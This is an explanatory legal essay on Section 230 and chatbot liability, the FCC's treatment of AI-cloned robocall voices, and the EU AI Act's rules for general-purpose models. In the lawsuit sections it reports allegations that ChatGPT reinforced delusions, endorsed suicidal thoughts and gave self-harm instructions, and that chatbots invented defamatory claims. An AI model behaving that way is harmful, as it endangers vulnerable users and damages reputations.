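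The central clause of Section 230 bars courts from treating a service "as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) gives the standard example that if Brown defames someone on Facebook, she is responsible and Meta is not.

Congress defined an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A website that shares responsibility for creating a user's post is therefore also a provider of that post and loses immunity for it. Read literally, this would expose a newspaper's website to liability for correcting the spelling in a reader's comment. Courts avoid that result by asking whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court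 for the western states, applied this test to the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them on the answers, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court refused immunity for those questions but granted it for whatever users wrote in an open comment box.

Law professor Eric Goldman collects newer examples in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. A federal court in California found that the flower marketplace Teleflora had not become a content provider by supervising its sellers' pages and profiting from them. Another California ruling went against LiveRamp, a data broker that compiled and sold profiles of people. The court treated LiveRamp as responsible at least "in part" for the profiles, though much of the information came from other sources. That precedent makes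 it harder to argue that a chatbot merely rearranges what other people wrote.

### Whose words are a chatbot's?

Nobody had posted the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen before ChatGPT generated it, so it is hard to name another provider whose information OpenAI was passing on. Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House of Representatives, told The Washington Post in 2023 that a company is protected only if it did not contribute to creating the content. If ChatGPT creates something illegal, he said, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden takes the same view. Judges need not follow the two lawmakers' later opinions, but here those opinions match the text that Congress enacted. When a Senate committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the immunity in 2023, he did not claim it and, according to Semafor, replied that he did not think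 Section 230 was "even the right framework".

The argument for immunity relies on how courts have treated algorithms. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that Facebook was not liable for software that suggested Hamas material to users, because the software treated that material like any other. By this reasoning, a language model also applies the same procedure to every prompt, and all its information about the world comes from text that other people wrote. Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, reports this argument from Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer who does not accept it because he thinks the code and the product still belong to the platform.

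Walke's argument is stronger. Facebook's software chose which posts to show, but each post had an author whom a victim could sue. When a chatbot composes a new falsehood, there is no such author. The chatbot cannot itself be the other "information content provider", as some have suggested, because the definition covers persons and entities, and software is neither. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that immunity for libellous AI output would leave the victim with no recourse against anyone.

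The argument for immunity is more persuasive when a chatbot repeats what a source wrote. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School told Fortune that courts are comfortable with software that pulls out quotations and snippets, as a search engine does. If a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant served him rotten oysters, the site has a stronger argument for immunity when its AI quotes his review.

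| What the site shows | Is the site immune? |
| --- | --- |
| The review as the diner wrote it | Yes |
| A sentence from the review, which software picked out | Probably |
| An AI summary: "One diner reports rotten oysters" | Unsettled |
| An AI summary claiming that inspectors closed the restaurant, which no reviewer wrote | Probably not |

The third row is difficult because the software wrote the sentence, but the false claim came from the diner. Under the material contribution test, rewording an existing libel arguably adds nothing to what makes it unlawful. But readers may trust a site's own summary more than they would trust one angry customer, and the summary may omit details that would have made them doubt him.

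Users complicate matters further because they write the prompts. If someone tricks a chatbot into producing a libel, the user and the company may both have created it. Goldman has suggested that courts might treat them as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. Since the statute covers anyone responsible "in part" for creating content, the user's share of responsibility would not restore the company's immunity. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, thinks it is hard to justify liability where a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. That rule would be sensible, but it is based on fault, and Section 230 does not contain it.

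### What trial courts have decided

Most of the relevant rulings come early in a lawsuit, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the claim can go ahead.

| Case | What the software did | Result | Section 230 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forrest v Meta (June 2024) | Helped to build adverts | Claim went ahead | No immunity at this stage |
| Ryan v X (December 2024) | Moderated posts | Dismissed | Immune |
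| Garcia v Character Technologies (May 2025) | Conversed with a teenager | Most claims went ahead | No ruling |
| Walters v OpenAI (May 2025) | Made a false claim about a third person | OpenAI won without a trial | No ruling |
| Bouck v Meta (March 2026) | Allegedly wrote part of some adverts | Went ahead, then failed on other grounds | No immunity at this stage |
| Suddeth v Meta (March 2026) | Spread adverts | Defence succeeded | Immune |

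#### Moderation and advertising

In Ryan v X, the federal court in northern California found no authority for the idea that a platform loses its immunity by moderating with AI, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a review of the rulings by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This is the easy case, because removing a post creates no content, whether a person or a program does it. The decision does not cover a platform whose AI writes its own note under the post, such as a correction that turns out to be false.

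Advertising is a harder case because the advertiser and the platform's software may both shape the final text. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam adverts that used his name and face. The judge distinguished publishing an advert from contributing enough to its content to lose immunity, and treated which of these Meta had done as a question of fact. The case could therefore continue, but the judge set no rule for how much contribution is too much.

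Bouck and Suddeth are close to a controlled comparison because both concerned Facebook adverts for a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks, and courts ruled on both in the same month. As Goldman explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the Bouck plaintiffs overcame Section 230 by alleging that Meta's generative AI had contributed to the adverts' wording. The Suddeth plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms had amplified the adverts, and lost on Section 230 grounds. Immunity for the same scam could therefore depend on whether the complaint accused Meta of helping to write the adverts or of distributing them.

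The Bouck plaintiffs gained little, because the court later held that federal securities law barred their claims. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the ruling on immunity made no findings of fact and does not bind other courts. Still, a platform that offers advertisers a tool to rewrite their copy now has reason to keep records of which parts the tool wrote and which the advertiser wrote.

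#### Garcia and the chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Judge Anne Conway did not rule on Section 230 immunity, and accounts differ on whether the company pleaded it. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on Garcia's side, told Fortune that the company did not, while Semafor reported that it did. Furlong was closer to the case, but the lack of a ruling is consistent with both accounts.

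Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered what its chatbots wrote. According to Futurism, Conway replied in May 2025 that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and refused to dismiss the case on that ground at such an early stage. She accepted that the app could be a product under product liability law, to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

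Libel suits against chatbot companies have also gone ahead without a ruling on Section 230. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had told a user that Walters was embezzling money from a gun rights group. The court first denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, took as a warning that false claims made up by a chatbot can create liability. But OpenAI won in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The user had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Walters could not prove harm.

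In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a similar suit against Google. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left the unprecedented issues for later, including his allegation, based on the chatbot's own output, that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model.

### Why appeals courts have not settled it

In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the application of Section 230 to products that transform or summarise content as a question of first impression, meaning that no court had resolved it. The Supreme Court could have defined the limits of Section 230 immunity in 2023, in a case about YouTube's recommendations. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch assumed for argument's sake that AI-written poetry would fall outside that immunity. The Court decided the case under anti-terrorism law and did not rule on Section 230.

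The closest appellate decision concerns recommendations. In 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from a claim that its "For You" page had shown a minor a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves. The court treated the selection of videos as TikTok's own expression. By that reasoning, text generated by a company's AI model would surely count as the company's expression too. But the decision conflicts with the 2019 ruling about Facebook, so a company can expect different treatment in Philadelphia and New York.

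A Ninth Circuit ruling may delay an appellate decision on whether Section 230 covers generative AI. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, reports that in California v Meta the court held that a company denied Section 230 immunity cannot appeal until the case ends. The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from northern California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta are based and where plaintiffs often sue them. A plaintiff whose whole case fails because of Section 230 can still appeal at once, so the first appellate ruling on Section 230 and generative AI may well come from a case that a company won in the trial court.

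EFF objects that small websites can't afford long lawsuits. The immunity used to end weak suits cheaply, before lawyers began exchanging documents and questioning witnesses. A forum with two employees may be little better off winning after three years of litigation than losing.

### Chatbots as products

Lawyers who sue AI companies increasingly treat the chatbot as a defective product. These claims target the company's own decisions, such as releasing an app without an age check or training it to agree with whatever users tell it. Plaintiffs developed the approach against social networks, where it matters a great deal because the harmful posts come from users. In November 2025 a California judge refused to end such claims against social media companies before trial, again rejecting their reliance on Section 230 immunity (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).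 Massachusetts's highest court allowed similar claims against Meta in April 2026. According to Goldman's *Technology & Marketing Law Blog*, the court's reading severely limits Section 230 in that state, or perhaps eliminates it.

Plaintiffs suing a chatbot company have less need of the product theory to avoid Section 230, because the company's software wrote the harmful words. The theory still helps them because in many states the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was not careless, and because a claim about missing safeguards is less exposed to the First Amendment than a claim about what the chatbot wrote. The line between the two kinds of claim is not always clear, since the same event can be described as harmful words ("The chatbot encouraged my son to kill himself") or as a design defect ("The company shipped a chatbot that does not stop when a user mentions suicide").

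In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed thoughts of suicide and told users how to harm themselves. A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate claims that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI failed to warn of the risks. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April the federal judge refused to pause the case while a state court hears the claim over the mother's death. The order concerned which court should go first and did not address whether OpenAI is immune.

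Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises OpenAI's defence in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it is not responsible because it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. It has also raised a First Amendment defence, which the widow of one victim has answered. That defence is hard to reconcile with Section 230, since a company that calls the output its own protected speech can hardly also attribute it to another provider.

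State governments have begun to sue as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, and *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. Eight more attorneys general filed suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that their complaints share long identical passages, many of which echo claims that Meta had settled in August.

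The suits over Grok's sexual deepfakes may test the immunity more directly, because X also hosts the pictures. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued xAI in January 2026 over images of herself. In her complaint, she calls Grok's output "xAI's own creation" and the product "unreasonably dangerous as designed" (The Verge, 2026). In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made from their photographs. Section 230 would give xAI a weak defence for making such a picture, but it would give X a stronger one for hosting a picture that a user made elsewhere and uploaded.

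### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have removed the immunity when the conduct behind a claim involved a service using or providing generative AI. According to Walke, Hawley proposed it because he expected courts to keep stretching Section 230 as far as they could, as they had for social networks. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill went no further.

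Its wording was broader than its purpose. A forum that used generative AI to translate a user's libellous post from Spanish could have lost its immunity for a libel the user wrote. Brown argues against a blanket exclusion. She thinks smaller companies would withdraw useful tools to avoid the legal risk, and she would leave the details to judges.

In September 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective design. That December Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham led a bill to repeal Section 230 altogether after two years. Senators who agree that AI companies should face lawsuits have therefore divided their effort between excluding AI from Section 230, creating a new kind of claim, and repealing the law entirely, which would affect every website that hosts comments.

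None of these bills has become law. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all* (June 2026) that GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation, gave one pending bill a 1% chance of enactment. He blamed well-funded opposition from technology companies. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

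### What inaction cost

People harmed by chatbots have kept more legal options than the bills' supporters feared. They have been able to sue for defamation, negligence, wrongful death and defective design, and states have used consumer protection law. No judge in the cases described here dismissed a claim about a chatbot's answer because of Section 230. The 2023 bill would not have helped Walters, whose case failed for other reasons, and the families suing OpenAI would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death.

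Congress's silence has mattered more for products that mix a company's words with other people's, such as AI summaries of search results. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google because an AI Overview included a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot* treats the case as a test of Section 230 immunity. For now, a small business in the United States has to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether it has a claim. The broadcaster DW reports that in June 2026 a Munich court, ruling on a similar complaint from two publishers, held Google directly liable for incorrect AI Overviews because the summaries were distinct content attributable to Google.

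A narrow amendment to Section 230 could have made a service responsible for false statements that its software adds, while keeping the immunity for quotations and faithful translations. Miers would go further and give generative AI its own immunity, designed for text that developers and users produce together. That could protect a careful start-up better than Section 230 does, but it would also bar some claims that plaintiffs can bring today.

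Lawsuits have had some effect even without a ruling on Section 230 immunity. OpenAI and Character.AI, which both denied the claims against them, told Fortune in 2025 that they had added parental controls in response. There was also heavy press coverage at the time, so the effect of the lawsuits is hard to separate from that of bad publicity.

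## American robocall law and cloned voices

No agency issues binding interpretations of Section 230, but Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees American telephone and broadcasting companies, to write the rules that put the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 into effect. On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a fake Joe Biden voice. On 8 February, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act, so callers generally need permission before they use one.

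### The ban on artificial voices

By 1991 companies could use machines to call thousands of homes and play a recorded sales pitch, a practice now known as robocalling. Congress found that people considered such calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message", so it based its ban on how a call is made. Callers may not use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a home line or a mobile phone without the recipient's prior express consent, except in an emergency or where the FCC has made an exemption. The ban also covers calls from abroad to people in the United States.

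The FCC's rules also require callers to get written consent before using an automated voice for advertising. Every automated message must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for it, and sales calls must offer a way to stop further calls. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, so a company that makes a million of them could owe $500 million.

The Act does not define "artificial". Speech synthesisers existed in 1991, but few people would have mistaken one for a human, let alone for a relative or the president. Still, "artificial" is not limited to a particular machine, and it easily fits a cloned voice.

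### The Biden call and the ruling

The New Hampshire call went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* describes a voice like the president's using his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey". It urged Democrats to save their vote for November, implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting then. The caller ID showed a number associated with a prominent local Democrat. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had organised the call and later said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he had done some work for Dean Phillips, a challenger to Biden for the nomination, but said he had acted alone.

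The FCC could respond quickly because it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023 and had written that voice cloning appeared to fall within the ban. On 16 January, five days before the Biden call, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this. Parents had been reporting fake kidnapping calls in their children's voices since at least April 2023, so more than nine months passed between the first well-known cases and the ruling.

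In its 2024 ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, the FCC reasons that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". It cites a 2023 judgment in which the Ninth Circuit counted a human-like sound originated by AI as an artificial voice, though only in an aside, since the case concerned text messages. The FCC also refuses to exempt software claimed to work like a live agent. It relies on its 2020 decision about soundboards, systems in which a human operator picks recorded clips to play during a call. That decision held that the operator's presence did not exempt such calls from the ban. No commenter opposed the 2024 conclusions.

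The law covered Kramer's call even without the ruling. He had a recording played to thousands of people, so the voice was "prerecorded" whether Biden, an impersonator or a computer had produced it. The ruling matters more for software that generates its replies during the call. Nothing in such a call is prerecorded, so the law can cover it only if the voice counts as "artificial".

### What callers may still do

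Robocalls that use AI-generated voices remain lawful under the same conditions as other automated calls, as the legal alert *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) pointed out. The FCC (2024) therefore exaggerated when it announced the ruling under a headline declaring AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

| Call | Does the ban apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A clinic's AI voice reminds a patient, who agreed to automated calls, of her appointment | No |
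| A campaign's AI voice calls voters' mobile phones without consent | Yes |
| The same campaign calls landlines without consent | No, because of an exemption |
| A volunteer reads out a script that AI wrote | No |
| A human starts the call and an AI voice takes over | Disputed |
| A fraudster speaks live through software that gives him another person's voice | Unclear |

The last case is hard to fit into the FCC's reasoning because a person is speaking. A court could still call the voice artificial, since the software simulates it, but the FCC didn't discuss this in its ruling. LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024) notes that the FCC also limited its ruling to "current" AI technologies.

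The Act also has little to do with deception. If the New Hampshire voters had agreed to automated calls from Kramer, its consent rule would not have stopped him from lying to them in Biden's voice. The legal action against him relied mostly on other laws.

### The penalties for the New Hampshire call

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which a separate rule forbids, so the fine did not depend on the new reading of "artificial". Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had agreed a month earlier to pay the FCC $1 million for vouching for the false number without checking it properly.

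The FCC had used the 1991 Act against an earlier election hoax that did not involve AI. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent tens of thousands of robocalls, many to majority-Black areas, falsely warning that people who voted by mail could face arrest or debt collection. The FCC fined them $5.1 million in 2023 for breaking the Act's consent rule.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under state election law for impersonating a candidate and for voter suppression, which carries up to seven years in prison. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not cover a primary that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned. On 13 June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him on all charges, although he had admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The verdict does not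 affect what "artificial" means in the federal Act.

The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group that encourages voting, sued Kramer, Lingo and two other companies involved in distributing the call. All three companies settled. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation accepted in a consent judgment that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". A court order against Kramer then ended the case.

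The first federal fine against the call's organiser came eight months after the call. That is quick by the standards of the EU's Digital Services Act, but the fine was for breaking caller ID rules, so it shows how fast the FCC enforces those rules. No later fine appears to have depended on treating an AI voice as artificial.

### No count of AI-voice calls

Nobody appears to publish a count of AI-voice calls, or of complaints about them, that would show whether the ruling reduced either. Such calls are hard to count because a person who hears a good clone often can't tell, and the caller doesn't have to reveal it. In a post on JD Supra, a lawyer estimated from anecdotal experience, without statistics, that callers and texters use OpenAI's technology for hundreds of millions of calls and messages a day.

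According to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*, illegal robocalls still numbered in the billions each month in November 2026. The ruling probably affects established companies most, since they have assets to lose at $500 a call and lawyers who tell them to obtain consent. Fraudsters who were already breaking the Act with recorded voices have no new reason to stop now that the FCC has confirmed that cloned voices are illegal too.

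### The ruling after Loper Bright and McLaughlin

When the FCC issued its ruling, two legal doctrines protected an agency's reading of a statute. One was the *Chevron* doctrine of deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court ended four months later in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo*.

The other protection came from the Hobbs Act, which sends challenges to FCC orders to the federal appeals courts and normally allows 60 days to bring one. Many trial judges had concluded that once this period passed, they had to follow the FCC's interpretation even in a lawsuit between private parties. In one such case, McLaughlin Chiropractic, a small medical practice, sued the drug distributor McKesson over unwanted fax adverts. The claimants included people who received faxes through online services, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) recounts. The FCC then ruled that such a service was not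 a "telephone facsimile machine", and the trial court followed that ruling.

On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the trial court had not been bound by the FCC's interpretation of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. District courts must interpret the Act themselves in civil enforcement cases, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". A company sued over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC got the law wrong in 2024, even though the 60-day period for challenging the agency's ruling directly has passed.

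For years the FCC treated a text message as a call, and most courts agreed, but the question is no longer settled. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result from the plain words of the Act, deliberately without relying on the FCC, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). In July the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, disagreed in a case about the national Do Not Call list. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the judges asked what "telephone call" meant in 1991 and concluded that it meant communication by voice. The two courts were applying different parts of the Act, so the conflict is less direct than it looks. But a company that sends marketing texts now has a defence in those states that the FCC's reading would once have ruled out.

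One of the FCC's rules on AI sales calls is also in doubt. *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports on a Maryland decision that rejected the FCC's rule requiring written consent for telemarketing calls, a requirement that the 2024 ruling applies to AI voices. The Act itself requires only "prior express consent", which people can give orally.

The core of the ruling is much safer than either of these. A judge who ignored the FCC and consulted a 1991 dictionary would very likely decide that a computer-generated voice is "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) concludes that companies still need consent. Other parts of the ruling are easier to challenge. The provision on home lines covers a voice used "to deliver a message", and a company could argue that software holding a conversation does something else. In a case about recordings described in JD Supra's *Illinois District Court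 Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*, a federal judge held that a caller does not "make" a call using a prerecorded voice if the recording comes in later. A company whose employees dial and say hello before handing over to an AI voice could make the same argument. That argument conflicts with the FCC's soundboard decision, but after *McLaughlin* the decision no longer settles the matter.

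As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled directly on AI voices under the Act. A Virginia man, William Lowry, has sued OpenAI over texts that another company allegedly sent using OpenAI's technology. He wants to hold OpenAI directly liable as the model's developer, which goes well beyond the FCC's ruling on callers. No decision in the case has been reported.

After these decisions, any American agency can still quickly announce that an old law covers AI, but its reading is secure only where judges would probably have reached it on their own. That favours cases like this one, where the old word already fits, and discourages bolder reinterpretations like the one the European Commission used to classify ChatGPT as a search engine.

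### Stalled rules and a petition on political calls

In August 2024 the FCC proposed rules written specifically for AI, which would define an AI-generated call as one that uses computational technology or machine learning to generate a voice or text. Read literally, this definition covers a speech synthesiser from 1991. Akin's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* lists the main duties. Companies asking for consent would have to say that the consent may include AI calls, and calls using an AI voice would have to disclose this at the start. People with disabilities who use AI to speak on the phone would be exempt.

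Even consumer groups had reservations about the proposed rules. Saunders and Carter (2024), in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, told the FCC for four of them that extra consent and disclosure were unnecessary for many AI calls. The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the rules. A disclosure requirement would at least have made it possible to start counting AI calls.

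Since then, the FCC has gained a Republican majority and has been considering whether to loosen the rules. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Club for Growth, a conservative economic group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or recorded voices on mobile phones without consent. Callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person at most three times in 30 days. The group argues that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, make polls more accurate and align the rules for mobile phones with those for landlines.

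Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, predicts "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, but only after a misleading call has been made, whereas the consent rule stops most unsolicited calls whatever their content. EPIC, a privacy group, also objects that there is no workable definition of a political call. I find consistency the strongest argument on the other side, since households with landlines already get these calls, but requiring consent for both landlines and mobile phones would also remove the inconsistency.

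The FCC may have a stronger legal basis for relaxing the ban than for extending it. *Loper Bright* leaves agencies more freedom where Congress has expressly given them a choice, and the Act allows the FCC to exempt some calls by rule or order. But an exemption for political calls alone could be challenged under the First Amendment. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls that collect government debts because it favoured one kind of speech over others. The comment period closed on 19 October. The midterm elections took place two weeks later, and no decision had been reported by early December.

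## The EU AI Act, rewritten for general-purpose models and amended in 2026

Unlike most of the laws described so far, the EU AI Act was written for AI, but legislators still had to revise it. The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not provide for models like the one behind ChatGPT, so Parliament and the Council added a chapter for them during the negotiations. They amended the finished Act in 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the rules on high-risk AI would have started to apply.

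### A draft that sorted AI by its use

The Commission modelled its draft on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for, checks it against the requirements and then sells it. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the draft would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It set strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or assisting surgeons, and left most software alone, including spam filters and video games. It mainly required chatbots to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

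Under the European Commission's draft *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its provider intended it for a use listed in Annex III. The draft defined "intended purpose" by what the provider wrote in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

Basing duties on a system's intended purpose works for software that does one job. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants knows that it is selling a high-risk system. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and its customers used it to write adverts, computer code and games. If a Dutch recruitment agency had used GPT-3 to rank applicants, OpenAI would have had no high-risk duties, because it did not intend the model for hiring. The agency would probably have become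 the provider of a high-risk system, and would have had to document training data it had never seen.

### Three attempts to fit in general-purpose models

The Council first dealt with the problem by exempting these models. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the presidency, proposed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). Its new Article 52a treated general-purpose AI as having no intended purpose, so selling it would trigger none of the Act's requirements. The drafters knew about generative AI, since the text mentions it when explaining what counts as an AI system, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release. The exemption came from applying the intended-purpose test consistently, and it put every duty on companies like the Rotterdam agency, which know how the model will be used but can't see inside it.

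A year later the Council changed its mind. The common position that the Council of the EU (2022) announced on 6 December added a new title for AI with many possible uses. Developers of such AI would have to meet some high-risk requirements where it might end up in a high-risk system, but a later implementing act from the Commission (binding rules for carrying out a law) would specify how. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, but diplomats had settled the wording before then.

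Parliament finished its version in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely used. Its committee report (European Parliament, 2023) proposed duties for "foundation models" regardless of how they would be used. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, check the quality of their training data, and register their models with the EU. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works used in training. Parliament went further than the Council's earlier texts by dropping the intended-purpose test for these models.

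According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the initial draft did not cover general-purpose models, and the spread of generative AI changed that. This is right about the strict duties, but the Council had begun work on covering these models before ChatGPT. The spread of generative AI also led some governments to resist binding rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, worried about European start-ups such as Mistral, asked for codes of conduct instead. In December the negotiators settled on light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most powerful. These duties became Chapter V of the Act.

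### The two tiers of Chapter V

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) still regulates systems according to their use, but it regulates models according to how general and capable they are.

| | Every general-purpose model | Models with systemic risk, in addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Describe tests and results in technical documents | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
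| Information | Help companies that build on the model to understand it | Report serious incidents to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission |
| Training data | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data | No further duty |
| Risk | No general duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft |

These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply for those models. Providers that publish a model under a free and open licence don't have to write the technical documents or inform other companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

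The Rotterdam agency is better off under the final text. It still becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, but the company that trained the model has to explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. However, the company behind a finished chatbot does not have to give the agency documents about the system if that company has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

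A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure this, so legislators used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

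### Testing the threshold against newer models

For a language model, a common rule of thumb puts training computation at about six operations for each parameter (another word for a weight) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these figures is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

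| Model | Release | Training operations | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | No |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25, by outside estimates | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | More than 10^26, by outside estimates | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | No |

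When the negotiators chose the threshold of 10^25 operations, the Commission thought it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Training a model above the threshold has also become affordable. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million in chip rental, so a run of 10^25 operations at the same cost per operation would cost around $17 million.

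The threshold also misses some strong models. DeepSeek-R1, built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests in January 2025. DeepSeek presumably trained it with well under 10^25 floating-point operations, and released it under an open licence. Unless the Commission designates such a model as posing systemic risk, its provider needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Llama 3.1 405B remains above the threshold, although many smaller models now do better.

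Checking the models of 2026 against the threshold is harder because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish training compute totals for their leading models. It would be surprising if any of these fell below a figure that GPT-4 had passed by 2023, so the presumption still identifies the most capable models. It is a less reliable guide to the models just behind them, because much of the recent progress comes from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and the Act counts only computation done before release.

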